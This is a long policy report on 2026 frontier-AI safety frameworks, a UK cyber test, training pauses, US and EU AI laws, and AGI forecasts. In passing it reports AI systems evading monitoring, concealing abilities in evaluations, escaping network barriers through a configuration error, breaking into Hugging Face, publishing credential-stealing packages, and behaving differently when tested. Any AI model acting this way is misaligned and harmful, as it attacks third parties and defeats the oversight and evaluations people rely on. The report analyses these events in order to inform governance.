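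OpenAI has seen this mainly when it instructs the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if-then commitments depend on evaluations, and a model that can hide its abilities could be rated below a threshold it had crossed. That did not happen with the Critical rating, since Astra showed more than enough ability to earn it, but it could happen with a later model or another threshold.

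### The British test of 1 December

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later said its own test results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would compromise the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

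Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. But even 78% would be remarkable, and models are improving quickly. AISI reported that in April, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete an older, easier test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The new attacks were also cheap. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives a median cost of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

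In the test, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, nobody was defending the network, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The results therefore show the models' abilities but not what a criminal could get the public versions to do. However, AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

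AISI published its results almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, and this delay is a problem for governments. AISI may have shared some findings with OpenAI earlier, but other organisations relied on the company's own account of its safeguards throughout the autumn.

### The pauses of 2026

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in summer | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra |
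| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January at the earliest | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | A "higher standard of safety", with no specific incident |

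Thresholds explain little about these decisions. Only the summer pause involved one, and a real break-in was at least as important. The September halt began after a research model used a configuration error to get around the barriers between it and the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. Anthropic also had no formal cyber threshold that required it to withhold Mythos in April.

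The frameworks can be read as covering the wrong stage, which is fairer than calling them irrelevant and concluding that companies act when something frightens them. Companies wrote them expecting most of the danger to come after release, from people misusing a model, but most of the alarming incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. OpenAI has changed its approach in response. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company now does its frontier training without live internet access.

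OpenAI also wants a "safety case" for each frontier training run, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is safe. Airlines and nuclear operators have long used such arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI called the full version an aspiration and doubted that it could soon be as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power. A safety case could still be a better method than a threshold, because it requires the company to show that a model is safe, whereas a threshold lets the company continue as long as no test has shown that the model is dangerous.

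The September halt also led to a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Like the circuit breakers proposed in China, this system would not help with a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the more deliberate of the two companies' pauses, but it may postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. If Anthropic would otherwise have built the first dangerous model three days before a rival, its wait postpones the first such model by only three days. If the rival was already ahead, the wait makes no difference. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the research group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a certain level appears anywhere in a country or in the world, which one company cannot do alone.

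The delay could still make Anthropic's next model safer. The company gets six more weeks to work on security and alignment, and it has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay also gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

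Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but it does not support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

### Companies as their own judges

The most common objection to the frameworks is that a company with a product to sell sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can then change the rules. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and the chief executive can make decisions without it. A critical review of OpenAI's 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer than the original but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

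It is also unclear how many people at OpenAI still do this work full-time. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The companies' main reply is that they are letting outsiders examine their systems. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and OpenAI has linked the arrangement to its promises under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI announced the agreements in the same week that California sued it, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

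This access is much better than none, but it has limits. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors also cannot stop a release.

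Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has partly accepted the objection. He wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and to block the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds unless their safety and security improve. This would turn companies' if-then commitments into legal requirements. By proposing it, he also acknowledges that voluntary commitments are not enough.

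### Different thresholds for the same danger

AI companies measure progress toward automating AI research differently, so a government that wants to know how close the industry is will get a different answer from each. OpenAI compares the speed of progress with 2024, Google DeepMind asks whether AI can replace a whole team at a similar cost, and Anthropic includes research in other fields that could upset the balance of power. A system that made research five times faster but cost ten times as much as the staff could count as Critical under OpenAI's framework and still fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold for full automation.

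The frameworks differ most on cyberattack, for which OpenAI's has two levels and version 3.0 of Anthropic's had none. Officials who saw only OpenAI's rating might conclude that its models were uniquely dangerous, when another company might have a similar model but no level to assign it.

OpenAI agrees that the industry needs common standards. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring every company to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of ability. They suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that changes steadily as models improve.

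Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published. Perplexity is closer to the computing-power thresholds that lawmakers use than to a test of what a model can do, and like those thresholds, it measures danger only indirectly.

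### Plans for superintelligence

The frameworks are least useful for AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so GPT-6 Astra and a system ten times as capable would get the same cyber rating, much as very different disasters get the top score in a national risk register. If a model reached Critical in AI research, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework does not describe those safeguards.

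In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute assessed eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people. The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, which may bias its grades, but the companies' safety frameworks give little reason to think it was too harsh.

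The companies answer that they can reduce the danger as they go. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that good choices can make it very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) responds that careful engineering works for today's systems, but that Amodei gives little argument that it will keep working. Nobody has evidence about superintelligence that could settle this. But the incidents of 2026 favour the critic, because they involved weaker systems at companies that were trying to be careful.

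OpenAI's recent statements go further than its framework. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI believes nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that whether to proceed should depend partly on democratic choices. Altman and Brockman have also proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went too far beyond human understanding. Society would set the limit and could raise it as safety techniques improved.

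This idea is more serious than anything in the three frameworks because it allows for the possibility that some level of ability has no adequate safeguard. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limit or what part governments would play.

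## Laws that make company frameworks compulsory

Laws in the EU and California now turn parts of AI companies' safety frameworks into legal duties, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU's code and California's law both list loss of control as a risk, but each company still decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. Regulators will learn a fair amount about models on sale but much less about models that a company uses only internally. The US federal government has been trying to override such state laws since 2025.

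### Who is covered and what they must do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risk and respond to incidents. Companies once made such commitments voluntarily, but a large developer that breaks its framework now violates the law and can be fined.

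SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

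The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model usually qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities, as Third Way, an American think tank, explains. The act gives little detail on how to manage the risks, so a voluntary Code of Practice provides it. The code's safety chapter lists four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Companies that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

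New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. They cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act closely follows SB 53, with a few differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York deadline in the table comes from The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written article.

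| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the most duties | Every provider of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Catastrophic risks | The code's four, including loss of control | Weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, evading control | Appear to follow SB 53 |
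| Main documents | Framework and model reports, sent to the Commission's AI Office | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Public framework; disclosures filed with the state |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator |
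| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are tiny for companies this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, earns $1 million in less than a day. The maximum EU fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. SB 53 also requires developers below the revenue threshold to report incidents, but sets no fine for those that fail to do so. This could apply to a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and nothing to sell.

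SB 53's computing threshold can also miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### When a model crosses a threshold

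Suppose an American company with $20 billion in revenue is training a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In early March 2027, a test shows that the model can automate entire attacks on well-defended networks, which crosses a threshold in the company's framework. Nobody has been harmed, and the company plans to release the model worldwide in June.

The company should already have notified the European Commission, because the AI Act allows only two weeks after a provider learns that a model will pass the computing threshold. If the company signed the code, it must now judge whether the risk is acceptable by the criteria in its own framework, and it may continue only if the risk is acceptable. At release it must give the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the safeguards adequate.

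In California, the company does not have to tell anyone in March that the model crossed the threshold. It must do whatever it promised in its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. If it assesses the risk from its own staff's use of the model, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally within three months. The public would find out in June, from the report the company must publish with the release. The company could also rewrite its framework to raise the threshold, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

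New York's requirements would be much the same, but the state's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might therefore be able to require prompt notice of a crossed threshold without a new law.

If the company cancelled the release and kept the model for its own researchers, outsiders would learn far less. The company would have to give California only the confidential summaries. In Europe it might have no obligations, because the act applies to models on the EU market and may not cover purely internal ones.

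### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a similar weakness in the rules on reporting incidents. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading a purely digital break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

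OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that the company never meant to release, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and that model went on sale in July during the incident. The institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more likely reason OpenAI had a duty to report. It also notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

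California's definition is narrower still. A developer must report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It must report a catastrophic risk only once the harm has happened. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if it judges that this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The institute concludes that the law will often not require a developer to report an agent that escapes a test and attacks another company.

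California may fix this. Executive order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a new definition that would cover the kind of loss of control seen at Hugging Face. OpenAI also wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The institute proposes making developers report events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not harm follows.

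### What planners can and cannot learn

Incident counts could be the most useful product for long-range planning. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report anonymised totals to the governor and legislature every year. Several years of totals would let officials calculate a rate. But under the present definition, the total could be zero even if all 80 of the OpenAI incidents that the state's attorney general alleges took place.

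Developers must review their published frameworks every year and justify any material change, so officials can also see which dangers each company expects and whether it is loosening its promises.

Models used only inside a company remain the largest gap. The California summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, so a company that studies internal risks less closely has less to disclose. The institute also finds nothing in SB 53 that authorises the state to share these summaries, so a federal official writing a national plan may never see them. The state can, however, pass incident reports to the federal government, and the AI Act lets EU regulators share some information with their American counterparts.

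Companies also do not have to look for dangers outside the legal definition. SB 53 does not cover harmful manipulation, which is on the EU code's list. It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which would seem to include much of the Pentagon's work with AI.

A finance ministry could not learn from any of these reports how AI is affecting the whole economy. If AI cut the pay of 10 million people by $5,000 a year, they would lose $50 billion annually, 50 times SB 53's threshold for property damage. None of that loss would count under the law, because wages are not property in this sense and the loss would not come from a single incident. A government would have to get this information from tax records and labour surveys.

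### Who should write the thresholds

Critics can fairly argue that these laws lock in the companies' view of risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards for safety plans and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law may also encourage companies to be vague, because a company is easier to sue over a precise promise than a vague one. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, which would have helped, but legislators removed that requirement.

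The usual reply is that regulators don't know enough to write the thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. It proposes that companies design the safety practices and the government verify them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly recommends starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

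Good evidence supports this reply. If Britain's AI Security Institute had written its mistaken forecast about its hardest test network into law, the law would have been out of date within months. Governments also compete with AI companies for a small pool of experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

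But the reply only justifies letting companies propose thresholds, not accepting them unchecked. SB 53 provides little of the verification that the Carnegie report recommends. The act doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold, and they want governments to harmonise, verify and enforce companies' commitments. The EU comes closest because its regulator receives companies' test results as well as their commitments.

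### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken the most prominent action. In August his office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

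News reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. This is consistent with the law's narrow definition of an incident, since Bonta can sue under a general business law without proving that anyone was hurt. SB 53 was supposed to provide information about such problems, but the state says it doesn't know the full scope of this one because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

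California is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with better monitoring and secure testing, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. A court might count many more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

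### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has not overridden the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

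The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency has the authority to erase a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to do so has been a statute. Pressure can still change state policy without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter version before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill similar to SB 53 died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

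The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53 and RAISE. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stay in force.

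Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need a single national standard and that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for these two acts, which are now nearly identical and place their main duties on a few very large companies. OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

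For planners, the content of a federal law matters more than whether it overrides state laws. If it overrode them without creating a national duty to report incidents, federal officials would have even less information than they do now, because states would have fewer reports to pass on. If the FRONTIER Act lapses with the present Congress, its sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority, after RAISE has taken effect.

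## Researchers' forecasts and expert surveys

Researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by surveying experts, pooling many people's forecasts, extending trends, and modelling how AI could speed up its own development. Most of their dates have moved much closer since 2020. In November 2026 some prominent forecasters expected AI that can take over AI research in 2027, while at least one other still expected full automation around 2040. No method has a track record of predicting AGI, and there is even less evidence on how much harm AGI would do.

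In April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They also separate three dates that forecasters often confuse: when such a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

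### Surveys of experts

In the best-known surveys, AI researchers estimate the year by which some kind of AI is 50% likely to exist. In 2023 the median estimate was 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The median estimate for the full automation of labour, in the same 2023 survey, was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the technology, which would explain some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all. This sensitivity to wording is the main weakness of surveys. The 2023 estimates are also old by the standards of AI.

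In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. AI solved one in September 2026, less than a year after the institute published the results. It took 88 hours, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds favoring the optimists' view over the pessimists' by 2.7 (81 ÷ 30). This is a rare case in which experts' numerical forecasts could be checked against events, though one question about mathematics can't settle when AGI will arrive.

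### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, thousands of people submit predictions, which the site scores once the answer is known. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has a good record on short-term questions with clear answers, but AGI is a harder subject because the site has to define it in terms a judge can check. Such a definition usually describes something easier to build than what most people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this makes forecasting platforms' dates too early compared with those from surveys.

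Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasts. In one tournament, experts and people with excellent forecasting records discussed the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially.

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Governments more often need answers to conditional questions, such as how much a new testing law would reduce the chance of a disaster. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. They have probably improved since, but nobody has shown that they are good enough to guide policy.

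### Extending trends

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when a company could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Analysts who put newer data into the same kind of model get dates around 2030.

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. The computing power that companies use to train the largest models has been growing four- to sixfold a year. At fivefold growth, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast date about four years too early. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would make the date 20 years too early.

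Other researchers extrapolate from trends in AI capabilities, such as METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI completes about half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such charts mislead because benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. Using OpenAI's data, he found that the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts predicted.

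Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer a date for AGI directly from benchmark results. It is less reassuring about hacking, because software can usually check whether a break-in has worked, and benchmarks are most informative for tasks that can be checked this way.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, the trends will steepen. Forecasters therefore try to measure the current speed-up and use it in a model where better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI.

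The best current measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It found that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to Anthropic employees' claims that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, since a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

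Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a fair reason, but a government that wants to plan around the figure has to rely on METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

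The AI Futures Project reacted most strongly. It is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

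Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods extend recent trends and put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration by November as METR found. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and are unsure what went wrong. Keeping only the matching runs makes the model fit one new measurement, but it doesn't show that the model correctly describes how AI speeds up research.

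Sceptics reply that research gets harder as it advances. If AI doubles the amount of research a company can do, and the next improvement takes twice as much research, progress continues at the old pace. Noahpinion describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. METR's finding shows that AI has recently more than made up for this at one company, but not how long that will continue.

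### The spread in late 2026

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in November. His *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) gives much earlier dates, partly because AI went so quickly from poor to superb at mathematics, which he thinks is similar to AI research. Two weeks later he hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil, which he summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports the forecast of Christiano, a safety researcher.

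| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

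Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies develop AI as fast as they can. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their reputations suggest, and Patel reports that both think the danger is serious enough to need a proper plan.

These forecasts are less independent than they look. Patel cites the METR report, Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest single source of evidence, and TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* presents Christiano's new predictions as a reaction to it. When officials hear three experts announce earlier dates, all three may be relying on this one report, which is heavily redacted.

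Forecasts also fluctuate. Late in 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus declared that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term and reported that a White House adviser felt misled. A year later Kokotajlo returned to 2027. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any particular date as a weak one, which seems right.

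They also say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little operationally. This is harder to accept, because a legislature could pass a law and an agency could train a response team by 2030, but neither could do much by mid-2027.

### What experts say about the harms

A forecast of when AGI will arrive gives a government little information about how much damage to expect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the harm that various AI risks could do over five years. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

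Asking experts to divide 100 points among levels of harm preserves information that a single score would lose. Suppose one expert gives 50 points to negligible harm and 50 to catastrophic harm, while another gives all 100 to the middle level, substantial harm. On a scale of 1 to 5, both average 3, but only the first expert is worried about a catastrophe.

The experts answered for two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Comparing the two sets of answers gives a rough estimate of how much those efforts would help, which is more useful to a finance ministry than a probability alone. Participants needed two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions, and people who choose to work on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are. Experts who revise their answers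 after seeing everyone else's may also converge without learning anything new about AI. The study covers five years, the same period the UK uses for accidents, so both have difficulty with dangers that might begin later.

The countries at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned a broader source for governments, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in producing *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.

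Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI had become better at working autonomously and that the risk of loss of control remained. Autonomous systems are a particular concern because people have less chance to step in before damage is done. Research on the future of jobs was divided. Early signs suggested that total employment might not fall, though demand for entry-level workers in creative professions was declining.

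AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that models can alter their behaviour to suit their setting, which makes safety tests harder to interpret. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even many clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. As models improve, officials may therefore have less reliable evidence about the risk of losing control of them.

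The report also goes out of date quickly. The first edition came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of that year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the report's lead writers, explained that one report a year could not keep up. The second edition appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so an official who relied on it that December would have missed the year's most relevant incident.

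### AI as a "normal technology"

Some researchers doubt that even very capable AI would change society quickly. In an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects took decades to spread through the economy. American factories, for example, began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. On this view, employers, regulators, courts and unions will also slow the spread of AI, and governments will have time to adapt.

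Sarma and colleagues describe some good evidence for this. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers studying the Danish labour market found almost no overall effect from AI up to early 2024. Both studies covered much weaker models than those of December 2026. But even Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models are a long way from automating all office work, because they are poor at learning on the job.

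Events in 2026 have made the view less reliable as a guide to security. Employers can decide when to adopt AI, but an AI attack doesn't depend on the victim's decision to adopt it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products, so AI can speed up AI research while the rest of the economy barely changes. Officials outside the companies might then see few signs of progress until a much more capable model appeared.

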